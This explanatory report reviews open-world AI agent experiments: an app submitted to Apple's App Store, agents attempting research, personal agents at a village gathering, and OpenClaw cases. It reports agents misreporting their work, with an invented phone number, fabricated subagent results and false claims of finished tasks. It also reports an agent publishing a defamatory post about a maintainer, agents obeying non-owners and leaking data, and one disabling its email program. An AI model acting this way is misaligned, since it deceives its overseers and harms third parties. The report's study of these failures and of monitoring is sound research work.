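The classification depends on whether a better agent would have needed the same help. Apple deliberately stops software from clicking on those login dialogs, so even a perfect agent would have needed a person. A better agent would not have needed help with the credentials, because the researchers had already provided them. When the agent asked for help, a team member suggested using them again and clearing the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory but never tried to sign in. It found an access key for Apple's system in the hidden folder where it belonged, and used it to resume watching the review.

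Kapoor and colleagues call this a failure of memory management rather than a gap in capability, since the agent could use the credentials once it found them. That diagnosis seems right, but on a ten-day task, keeping track of passwords is a large part of being able to do the job, as it was for the Village agents that forgot they had Twitter accounts.

### Was the crash the agent's fault?

The OpenClaw crash is the most debatable entry in the table, and Kapoor and colleagues describe it as a judgement call. A better model would not have prevented it. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* supports their caution, since it also found failures in the surrounding software that were easy to mistake for failures of the model.

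On the other hand, the team left OpenClaw mostly unmodified so that the results would reflect what an ordinary user could expect, and ordinary users get the crashes too. Whether the crash should count depends on what the experiment is meant to test. It shouldn't count in a test of Claude Opus 4.6, but it should in a test of whether a spammer could start this agent and walk away, because somebody had to notice the crash and restart the program. Readers interested in the second question can change the count of avoidable interventions from one to two, but only because the team recorded what happened and how they classified it.

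### What turned up in the logs

Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent entered a made-up one from those reserved for fiction instead of asking the team for a real one. It did ask for help with the credentials during the same run. Kapoor and colleagues say it is hard to predict when an agent will ask and when it will make something up.

The researchers suspect that their instructions contributed. The instructions told the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and an invented phone number doesn't register as a request. If it had asked for one, the table above would probably have a sixth row. The measure therefore rewarded the agent for hiding a problem, and the researchers needed the logs to discover it.

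The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, so the team's once-a-day check had little chance of catching the fictional number before submission. The team had plenty of time to correct it during the ten days of waiting, but they noticed it only in a later review of the logs, and Apple approved the app with the number on file. The harm was trivial, but as with the Village's email to Rob Pike, a complete recording made it possible to explain the mistake afterwards and did not prevent it.

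The logs also showed the agent making a welcome cut to its own costs without being prompted. Early in the wait, it was spending about $35 an hour on twelve checks for changes, or almost $3 a check, and taking its whole history into each one. It then began handing the checks to subagents, which don't carry that history, and keeping shorter daily memory files. The cost fell to $3 an hour, or about 25 cents a check.

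If both rates held steady, the total bill implies that the agent ran at the higher one for only about eight hours. Ten full days at $35 an hour would have cost $8,400. The reported cost of $1,000 therefore depended partly on the agent's own behavior, and another run might have cost several times as much.

The agent used the cheaper method without being asked and without approval. It had also acted on its own with the phone number, but this time the result was good.

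### Telling Apple

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about their results four weeks before publishing them. They borrowed this practice from computer security, where someone who finds a security flaw in a product often warns the maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before criminals read about it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Apple has no single bug to fix. The worry is that spam would be cheap. A spammer would have to set up the agent only once, and each further app would cost about $25 in model fees, or about $25,000 for 1,000 submissions. The spammer would still need a person to handle the two-factor dialogs and, if following Apple's rules, the releases. Four weeks is enough time to add a small check, such as sending a code to the phone number on the form, which would have caught the number this agent made up, but it is not much time to prepare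 a review department for thousands of extra apps. Kapoor and colleagues cite reports that App Store reviews were already slowing down, possibly because of coding agents, although developers were still publishing far fewer apps than at the 2016 peak.

The researchers do not report a reply from Apple or any change to its review process, so their account does not show whether their warning led to a correction. They could do little beyond sending it, because only Apple could change the process. In Project Vend, by contrast, the people who saw Claudius sell at a loss could rewrite the scaffold themselves.

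Apple was also a third party. The notice described results, so it came after the company's reviewers had handled the app, and the researchers don't mention asking permission beforehand. Asking might have spoiled the test, since reviewers who knew about it would probably have looked harder at the app. Apple had to review only one working app, and the team had kept its dry runs out of the queue. This imposed much less on others than the Village's hundreds of emails did, and the researchers told Apple about the experiment before making it public.

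### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues say that almost every earlier open-world evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability. They make six recommendations, most of which address problems that they or others had encountered.

1. **Say what the test measures.** The software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser in a week, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had Claude agents write the C compiler. Enthusiasts admired how long the agents had worked productively, while critics pointed out that the products were poor. One user complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", usually the first program a beginner writes. The two camps were judging different things, and the experimenters hadn't said which one they meant to test.
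2. **Record every intervention.** Humans may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test, but they should note when, why and how. Otherwise readers may credit the agent with work that a person did.
3. **Analyse the logs and publish them.** The App Store's approval gave no hint of the invented phone number or the cheaper checks. Publication also lets outsiders look for things the team missed.
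4. **Monitor in real time.** A second agent could read the first one's actions as they happen and flag anything odd. This recommendation responds to the phone number and to the Village's unsolicited emails. CRUX had no such monitor in its first run and planned to add one. A flag helps only if somebody is awake to see it or the software can pause the agent, which the recommendation doesn't spell out.
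5. **Do dry runs.** Bugs in the scaffold can otherwise ruin the main run, which may be the only one the team can afford.
6. **Report the cost.** Readers need it to judge how soon other people could do the same thing, and whether a bigger budget would have achieved more. The breakdown can matter more than the total. A reader who saw only the $1,000 would think that app-store spam costs 40 times what it does.

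The recommendations mostly improve what people can learn after a run. Only real-time monitoring, the one recommendation the team had not yet followed, could have stopped the agent from submitting the false number.

### One success in one attempt

The App Store result comes from a single complete run. It shows that the agent can do the task but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed, since an agent that succeeds only one time in five could have produced the same result. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

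Low reliability would be a serious problem for a business that needed its app published by Friday, but less of one for a spammer. At $25 an attempt, an agent with a one-in-five success rate would get an app published for about $125 on average, assuming rejections add no other costs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting measures such as successes per dollar, or the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, when a team can afford the extra runs.

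Nobody can repeat the run exactly, either. Apple may change its forms, and a future agent might find the published account of this experiment online and follow it. Other researchers can still use the released logs to check whether the agent did what the team says, but Kapoor and colleagues admit that the logs may contain behaviour they haven't noticed.

### Handing agents a research question

Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to run a new experiment every one or two months and reports that the team had completed several by May. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from that summer, agents did much worse than the one that built the app. The researchers took the main research question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each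 question to an agent, and asked people who had written the original papers to grade what it wrote.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw. Each had six days and $3,000 in model fees, plus paid access to processors for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

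The team lists three interventions. It worked around a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable. The extension and the rewrite are more generous than any intervention in the App Store run, because no outside obstacle made them necessary. This help would have cast doubt on an acceptance, but the reviewers rejected both papers despite it, which makes the failure more convincing.

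The OpenClaw bug suggests that the crash in the first experiment was not just bad luck. OpenClaw mishandled the signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session. The team's workaround restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its files. It did so 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts changed the outcome, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in number.

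They also repeated one of the two tasks with another company's model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. One rerun can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, but it makes OpenClaw a less likely explanation for the failures. The App Store experiment has no comparable check.

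Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Written predictions make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious. They are especially useful here because, as the team discloses, some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and a failed research agent fits that view.

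*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary of the study, reports that analysing the logs took more than a hundred hours. The analysis found that one agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository, and that subagents had invented or misreported results in five cases. The main agent caught all five because its instructions told it to double-check the subagents' work. The Village's agents, by contrast, spent days looking for o3's nonexistent contact list. Catching all five is encouraging, but the count would not include a false result that fooled both the main agent and the people reading the logs.

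Kirgis and colleagues also write that the earlier agent "autonomously built and shipped an iOS app". The first paper, by much the same team, was more careful and said that the agent did not fully automate the process. The later paper leaves out this caveat, much as doubts disappear from the Village agents' notes.

### 57 messages from the operator

Most operators won't manage a hundred hours of reading for a handful of runs, so some of the same researchers have built a tool to help. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that arranges a long log on a timeline, marks recorded events such as messages from humans, and uses AI models to label what the agent was doing at each stage. A reader can click on any label to see the part of the log it describes. The labels can be wrong even when several models agree, so a person still has to check the important ones.

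Their example is a run on one of the two research questions. The main agent started subagents 79 times, and their work accounted for 89 percent of the run's roughly 13 million tokens. The timeline shows a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found by reading, but it isn't independent confirmation because several people worked on both papers.

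The tool also counted 57 messages from the human operator, while Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions. Both numbers could be correct, since many of the messages may have been routine replies or login details, and the example may not be one of the two main runs. But a reader would want to see all 57 to judge how much help the agent had. It's also unclear which model did the work. Pilditch and colleagues call it Claude Opus 4.7, while Kirgis and colleagues say the OpenClaw runs behind their results used Opus 4.8. They had tried other models before settling on Opus 4.8, so the example may be an earlier trial.

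The logs would probably settle both points, but as of August 2026 the team had not released them for this research question because the original paper was still unpublished.

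## Personal agents for 239 residents at one gathering

From 30 May to 27 June 2026, the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, offered a personal AI agent to everyone who stayed for more than a day. In each experiment described so far, one organisation decided what its agents should try to do. Here, hundreds of residents could decide for themselves, and some built new tools for their agents. This was closer to outsiders experimenting freely than anything the customers of an AI-run shop could do, and it happened within a programme with named organisers.

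Edge City, which runs the gathering, set up the Agent Village Experiment with Cosmos Institute, an organisation that funds AI prototypes and runs fellowships. The experiment is separate from Sage's AI Village. Kosters, Law and Vendrov, who led the experiment, described the results in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (2026), which Cosmos Institute published about a month after the event. The report includes counts, anecdotes and lessons, but not the logs behind them.

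### What residents got

Residents talked to their agents through the messaging app Telegram. Most agents ran on Hermes, an open-source scaffold, and each had its own container, a walled-off space on a rented server. They could access the village calendar, the attendee directory and a store of notes from talks. An agent could recommend events, book a place at one, answer questions about bikes and dinner, and look for people its owner might want to meet. According to Edge City's *What Can My Agent Do?*, a wiki page for residents, each agent also sent three unprompted messages a day: a morning brief, an afternoon summary of connections and an evening question.

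The organisers preloaded $25 of model credits for each resident and chose a cheap default model. Residents who already ran their own agent, for instance in Claude Code, could add the village's tools to it instead.

The organisers and residents therefore split the operator's role, much as happens on Andon's Pion platform. The organisers supplied the scaffold and the residents supplied the goals. Each resident signed in with the email address from their application, so the organisers could match each agent to a ticket-holder.

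### From 9,688 possible introductions to 147 chats

The most detailed figures concern introductions. A resident told the agent what they were looking for, such as a co-founder or a new home for an 85-pound dog. Index Network, the main technical partner, stored these requests and searched for people with compatible interests. The two people's agents then negotiated, and either agent could ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, suggest a better reason to meet, or refuse. If both agents agreed to continue, the suggestion could go to the two people, who decided whether to accept it.

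| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes residents gave their agents | 505 | |
| Possible introductions | 9,688 | About 19 for each wish |
| Offers shown to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Offers accepted | 147 | 25.7% |

The 5.9 percent mostly shows how strict the filtering was. A looser filter would have produced more offers from the same residents, and nobody has checked whether the discarded introductions were worse than the ones people saw.

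The 25.7 percent is a little more informative, because people chose whether to accept. But accepting an offer meant only that they started chatting. Kosters and colleagues tell some pleasant stories, including one about two people who discovered a very niche shared hobby, but they don't report how many different people the 147 chats involved, or how many of the chats led to a meeting, a friendship or a joint project.

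There is no comparison group either, and people who spend a month eating together would meet each other even without agents. Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published a plan predicting that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones. The July report doesn't include that comparison, which would have helped, although sociable people probably use their agents more.

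The agents held 11,593 negotiating sessions, and 82 percent of these ended within two exchanges. The median session behind an accepted introduction lasted 4.9 seconds, while the median time from discovery to both people agreeing was 20 hours. No resident could have followed the negotiations as they happened, but both people had to agree before they started a conversation, and either could turn down an unwanted introduction with one refusal. Rob Pike, by contrast, had no chance to refuse the AI Village's email before he received it.

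That check does not cover what agents revealed to each other during negotiations. Most negotiations never led to an offer, so most owners probably never learned what their agent had said about them in those sessions. Index is now building a screen where people can see what their agents do on their behalf, which suggests that residents could not easily see this in June.

### Ten thousand dollars and 82 stand-ins

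Agents also helped residents take part in decisions about a community fund of $10,000, plus up to $10,000 in matching money. They used Simocracy, a system led by the technology company Protocol Labs. A resident created a "Sim", an AI persona with a set of values and a speaking style, and the Sim judged proposals in the resident's place. Residents created 82 Sims, and there were 35 proposals.

In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim wrote out its reasoning and drew a curve showing how much good it expected from each additional dollar given to a proposal. A Sim might decide, for example, that the first $200 for 3D-printer filament would be very useful and the next $200 hardly useful. A program called the S-Process combined the curves and divided $1,000 among the proposals. The results, listed on a public ledger, included money for the filament, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket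 hat made from recycled fishing nets.

The allocation may be "a mirror of the village", as Kosters and colleagues call it, but nobody appears to have asked the residents to divide the money themselves, so there is nothing to compare it with. Of the two owners quoted in the report, one thought the Sim had voted much as they would have, and the other liked the Sim's snarky manner but had to correct one of its votes. The organisers could have asked all 82 owners to judge a few proposals before seeing what their Sims had decided, and counted how often owner and Sim agreed.

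The owners did not confirm the final allocation before it went on the ledger. Kosters and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any more serious use would need that confirmation, along with rules for correcting and withdrawing decisions. They also worry that people who send a Sim will read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments, even if the Sim votes exactly as they would.

It isn't clear whether anyone received the money. The wiki told residents the village funds proposals "with real money", but the July report describes only recorded allocations. Nodes Digest, a newsletter about experimental communities, says none of the treasury figures represent money paid out. It gives no source and appears to mistake the 82 Sims for 82 simulations, so its claim doesn't settle the question.

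### Selfies, werewolves and a constitution

Residents also built places for agents to meet. A resident named Oshyan made Agent Commons, a forum where agents wrote 469 posts. They introduced themselves, replied to one another and worked on a "living constitution". The July report doesn't quote the constitution or say whether it changed how any agent behaved.

The forum and the fund weren't complete surprises. The organisers' plan had included a shared space for agents and a small pool of money if a partner wanted to pay for one. Other additions were harder to foresee:

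- Around twenty residents wrote rules for how their agents should negotiate, though the organisers hadn't suggested it.
- Justin Melillo built Turing Falls, a visual world whose inhabitants came from residents' persona files. It could send residents selfies from their agents.
- Jack Mielke built Vibe World, a grid in which personal agents could move around and talk.
- Antony Evans built Edge Book, where agents had inboxes and friend requests and played a version of Werewolf, a party game in which some players have to lie about who they are.

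The werewolf game might interest safety researchers because it gives agents a reason to deceive each other where the lies do no harm. The organisers report no results from it.

These additions are the best evidence that outsiders do things an operator wouldn't. Unlike Claudius's customers, residents could change what the workspace allowed, because the organisers had published its code and accepted improvements to it.

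### What residents knew about the recording

Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), the presentation shown to residents at a set-up session, told them that outside companies' models would process their messages, so they shouldn't share passwords or sensitive financial or health details. It said that an agent would ask before sharing a profile or a wish with the village, and that residents could reset their agents or leave at any time. For more information, it referred them to consent and privacy pages on the project's website.

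It also promised that private chats with an agent would not be shared with other residents or their agents. This did not rule out the organisers reading them. The July report counts 4,866 recorded messages from residents and cites a "hosted-agent archive" as a source for one of its charts, so the organisers kept at least some of this material.

| Record | Who could see it, as far as the published material shows | What the organisers have published |
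|---|---|---|
| Private chats and agent memory | The owner, and the companies processing the messages; organisers' access not described | A message count and some quotations |
| Wishes and negotiations | Index Network; other agents saw what a negotiation revealed | Counts, categories and a few examples |
| Sims' reasoning and allocations | Anyone | The public ledger |
| Posts in Agent Commons | Public | A count |
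| Use of model credits | Organisers, as a combined total | 17.5 billion tokens |

The organisers had promised hypotheses registered in advance, surveys before and after, and structured logs of what agents did with each other. The July report doesn't mention the surveys or the registered hypotheses. An anonymised dataset and a formal report were due by September 2026, but neither appears to have come out by early October. For now, outsiders can check the ledger and perhaps the forum, but not the private chats or the negotiations.

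### A log of the agent is a log of its owner

Privacy may be a good reason for the missing dataset. Sage can publish nearly everything its agents do because little of it concerns anyone's private life. A personal agent's log contains what its owner worries about, whom they hope to meet and what they want from the next few years. About 4 percent of the 505 wishes at Edge Esmeralda, or roughly 20, concerned matters such as grief, identity or spiritual searching. Index offered an incognito mode for these, though the July report doesn't explain what the mode hid or from whom.

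Removing names wouldn't protect people much in a community this small. Anyone who spent June in Healdsburg could probably work out who was trying to rehome a very large dog, and could then read whatever else that person had told their agent.

Consent is also incomplete when only the agent's owner gives it. If a resident asks an agent how to make peace with a housemate, the log also contains information about the housemate. The shared village data included the attendee directory and the history of the main group chat, which agents could summarise on request. The plan was for more than 500 attendees, so more than half may have had no agent, but agents could read what they posted in the chat. The presentation doesn't mention asking those people for consent.

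The organisers warned residents to keep secrets out of the chat, but also told them that an agent improves the more it knows. In the second week they encouraged people to ask their usual chatbot for an account of everything it knew about them, remove anything too private, and give the rest to the village agent. This is convenient, but it moves years of conversation into an experiment in one afternoon, and people may miss details they should remove.

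Recording also limits the research. People who know that someone may read their messages, and who have been told not to mention money or health, will hold back. Researchers therefore can't observe what happens when someone gives an agent their bank login and medical history, as a private user may well do.

One compromise is to publish what agents do to other people and keep private what their owners tell them. Simocracy partly worked this way, with public votes and private chats. But if an agent announces that its owner supports a proposal, a reader of the public record can't tell whether the owner ever said so. Someone would have to check the private chat or ask the owner, who may never see the announcement.

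### Invented details and empty accounts

The organisers report several failures. Agents invented personal details and credited their owners with ideas they had never had. One early tester found the set-up "10/10 smooth" and then noticed that the agent had hallucinated a summary of them. When dozens of people tried to create agents at the first workshop, the hosting system could not handle the load and the live demonstration failed on stage. Some attendees were frustrated. The organisers do not say how often these problems occurred or what happened after an agent misrepresented someone.

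The July report mentions no serious harm, leak of private data or successful manipulation of an agent. It doesn't claim that none occurred, or describe a search for them. The plan predicted that some agents would collude or pursue strategies their owners wouldn't endorse, and said the formal report would include a section on such behaviour. The July report doesn't say whether that prediction was correct.

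The paper gives more attention to a collective failure, in which the agents used up the shared supply of model credits. Kosters and colleagues conclude that agents can each serve their owner well and still cause trouble for the group. That is true in general, but in this case the agents' default settings may have used more of the credits than the residents' own messages did. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens while residents sent 4,866 messages, or about 3.6 million tokens per message. Much of that processing probably went into scheduled tasks, background work and resending long histories to the model. If all 239 agents had sent three automatic messages a day for four weeks, they would have sent about 20,000, though the real number was lower because residents created their agents gradually.

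### How different were the 239?

Sage gave its agents 16 goals in nine months, while these residents expressed 505 wishes in four weeks. By that measure the wishes were much more varied, but many were requests to meet somebody, and early messages to the agents were mostly about dinner, bookings and which talks to attend. Agents averaged about 20 messages each over the month.

The residents were also self-selected. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that Edge City attracts an unusually high proportion of builders. Before the event, its *Coasean bargaining in the real world* offered free tickets to people in the institute's network. In *edge city recap*, fazexpoint (2026), a participant who paid $800 for a week, describes being delighted to meet people working on the same things. Builders are good at inventing new uses for agents, but people who share meals for a month have strong reasons not to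 use their agents against each other, and nobody is known to have tried anything like ChaosGPT.

Most of the agents also shared a scaffold, a default model and a set of tools. A flaw in any of these could affect nearly all the agents at once, as the hosting failure did, so the 239 agents amount to far fewer than 239 independent tests. The organisers kept the agents' powers narrow and instructed them to confirm before acting. These precautions were responsible, but they ruled out many of the mistakes that a private agent with a payment card could make.

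The design brought in a lot of variety in what people wanted and some in what they built, but little variety in models or permissions, and little ill intent. The residents who brought their own agents probably added the most technical variety, but they are the hardest to find in the record because the 4,866 messages cover only agents that the project hosted. Residents could also run a hosted agent on their own OpenAI subscription instead of the project's credits, and the organisers' running total presumably excluded those tokens.

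## Privately run agents: the OpenClaw cases

Most people who run an agent privately have no organisers, unlike the residents of Edge Esmeralda. In early 2026 many of them started using OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that also ran the agent in the iPhone app experiment. That February, one OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. An explanation came only after six days, and it was anonymous.

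### What an owner gets, and what gets recorded

OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer or a rented one. It connects a language model the owner chooses to a messaging app, where the owner gives instructions, and to tools for running programs, browsing and handling files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a personal machine the agent can by default reach every local file, credential and service.

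The agent's personality and standing instructions are stored in plain text files, including SOUL.md, and the scaffold adds these files to every prompt. The agent can edit all of them, and the default SOUL.md includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." A few weeks after set-up, an agent may therefore be following instructions that its owner did not write.

Two timers let an agent act without a message from its owner. A "heartbeat" prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, and scheduled tasks run at set times.

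By default, the agent keeps a long-term memory file and a daily log. The model writes both and can rewrite them, so they are its own account of events rather than a verbatim record. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software also saves session transcripts, including the agent's conversations with its owner, on the machine where it runs. The company serving the model receives the prompts, and each website can record only what the agent does there, so the owner has by far the fullest record.

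The usual evidence of how fast OpenClaw spread is the number of sign-ups to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and Shapira and colleagues give 2.6 million for the first weeks. It is hard to tell from these figures how many people were involved. When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, security researchers at the company Wiz found its database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts ran the agents, an average of 88 each. The number of accounts is only a rough guide to the number of OpenClaw users, many of whom may never have joined Moltbook.

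### A closed proposal and an angry post

Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The volunteers who maintain it require a human to be involved in any new code, to limit their workload.

On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make a few lines of code run faster. The account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the proposal and explained that the task was meant for human contributors. He had written up the task as practice for newcomers, and he says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took him longer than making the change himself would have.

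*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes what happened next. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted similar improvements from him. It then published a post on 11 February accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping, and linked to it under the closed proposal. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. The lessons it listed afterwards included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

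The agent complained that the project had accepted Shambaugh's 25 percent speed-up and refused "my 36% speedup". But the copy of the proposal in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* attributes the 36 percent to benchmarks in the task description, which Shambaugh had run himself. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines to be worth the effort, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from a human either.

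Willison (2026) recorded that by 12 February the agent had posted an apology and still seemed to be running. It left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

The attack convinced some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its blog. He also worried about how other AI systems would interpret the attack. In his first post, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he asked what ChatGPT would tell an employer who used it to review his job application. By the next day, the news site Ars Technica had covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It later retracted the article.

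Shambaugh calls the attack defamatory in his posts, but in March he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous because the untrue parts hadn't materially damaged his reputation (*The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*).

### Looking for the operator

Shambaugh asked publicly for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The data show that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Shambaugh found that the attack came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. A person would have had to sleep, so this is good evidence that software was running the account. But someone could still have sent the agent an instruction in the eighth hour, and Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss that a person could have steered it part of the time.

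Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* excerpts the operator's statement, which says the agent had been running for about two weeks. Shambaugh quotes much more of the statement. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's instructions were to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

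The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up, and claimed to have reacted to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". As written, one sentence of the statement contradicts this ("I did tell it what to say or how to respond"), but a "not" is probably missing, and Shambaugh takes the statement as a denial. Outsiders can't check the statement against the operator's messages to the agent.

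The statement also included the soul file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold its ground when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator didn't know when the lines about holding its ground and free speech were added, so the agent may have written them.

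| Record | Who had it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals, comments and blog posts | GitHub | Nearly everything, with times |
| Soul file | The operator | One version, with no history of edits |
| Messages between operator and agent | The operator | A few that the operator chose to quote |
| Full session transcripts | The operator, unless deleted; perhaps parts at several AI companies | Nothing |
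| Details that could identify the operator | GitHub and an email provider, probably | Nothing |

The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the model as unidentified. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to the email provider, and that even this might not be enough.

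Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to. He thinks the attack was too long and came too quickly for a person to have written it by hand, and the operator's own prose has spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. He gives a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, because an anonymous person could have made up both the statement and the soul file. He gives the remaining 5 percent to a human posing as an agent. These odds are sensible, but the evidence about the agent's autonomy comes largely from the operator, who has the most reason to exaggerate it.

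### Moltbook: public posts by unknown authors

Shambaugh cites a study of Moltbook as one reason to take seriously the possibility that a human was posing as an agent. The same doubt applied to thousands of accounts on Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where people can read but only agents are supposed to post. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and issued manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

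Readers of a Moltbook post couldn't tell how much of it came from a person, or whether the agent's owner had asked for it. In Hotel Existence's *OpenClaw Adventures*, a blogger describes telling his agent to write about replicants and social networks. The agent replied that it needed to set up Moltbook first, although it had already posted there, and he needed three or four more exchanges to get the post published. Other users didn't see these exchanges, so the agent appeared to have chosen the topic itself.

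People could also post without using an agent. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

Li tried to distinguish agents acting alone from agents under human direction by when they posted. Moltbook's instructions tell an agent to check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and repeated human prompting should make the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

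The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only the 9,838 with at least five posts could be scored. Of these, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, such as the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

A security breach allowed a partial check of the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so a human had to reconnect each one. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing tend to have attentive owners, but an owner who quickly reconnects an agent isn't necessarily writing its posts.

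The timing test probably undercounts autonomous agents, for several reasons:

- An agent can check the site regularly and post only sometimes. If it posts at random on half of its visits, its score is about 0.7, which puts it in the ambiguous group although nobody is prompting it.
- If the calculation treats the shutdown as an ordinary gap, even an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for the full 14 days would score just over 1. It would count as human-influenced because the website broke.
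- The timers themselves were unreliable. Shapira and colleagues, who were running OpenClaw agents at the time, report that heartbeats had bugs and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives another reason to doubt Li's test. Counting comments as well as posts, it found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lived accounts on Moltbook. But half of the gaps between their actions were shorter than four minutes, and the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a human typist. These accounts were both automated and irregular, which the test doesn't allow for. Automation doesn't prove autonomy either, since a person can write a script that floods the site. Li found four accounts, coordinated to within a second, that produced 32 percent of all comments until the platform intervened.

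The 54.8 percent is therefore a weak estimate. Shambaugh cites it as the share of Moltbook activity that came from humans masquerading as bots, though he adds that it may include prompted agents. Li's figure is the share of scored accounts that were human-influenced, which includes accounts where somebody merely seems to be prompting a real agent. Li's claim that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is also too strong. The evidence supports only the claim that nobody has shown any of the six stories to be the work of an agent acting alone.

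*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts describe themselves, did not check that the accounts were non-human. It instead limits its conclusions to text that reads as if an agent wrote it. This is a careful use of the data, but it does not show what agents do when nobody is prompting them.

### Agents of Chaos: similar agents with known owners

Shapira and colleagues ran the same kind of agent, but they knew who owned each one and who was talking to it. Their study was under way on 10 February, the day MJ Rathbun submitted its code. They set up six named OpenClaw agents on rented machines, separate from anyone's personal files. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, memory, almost unlimited control of their own machines, and access to two servers on the chat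 service Discord.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and were encouraged to try to break them. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used large amounts of computing power. Some accepted a false identity as real, the same weakness Andon Labs had found when a customer copied an employee's Slack profile. Agents also passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims on to other agents.

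In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program. It never properly checked whether the sensitive information was gone.

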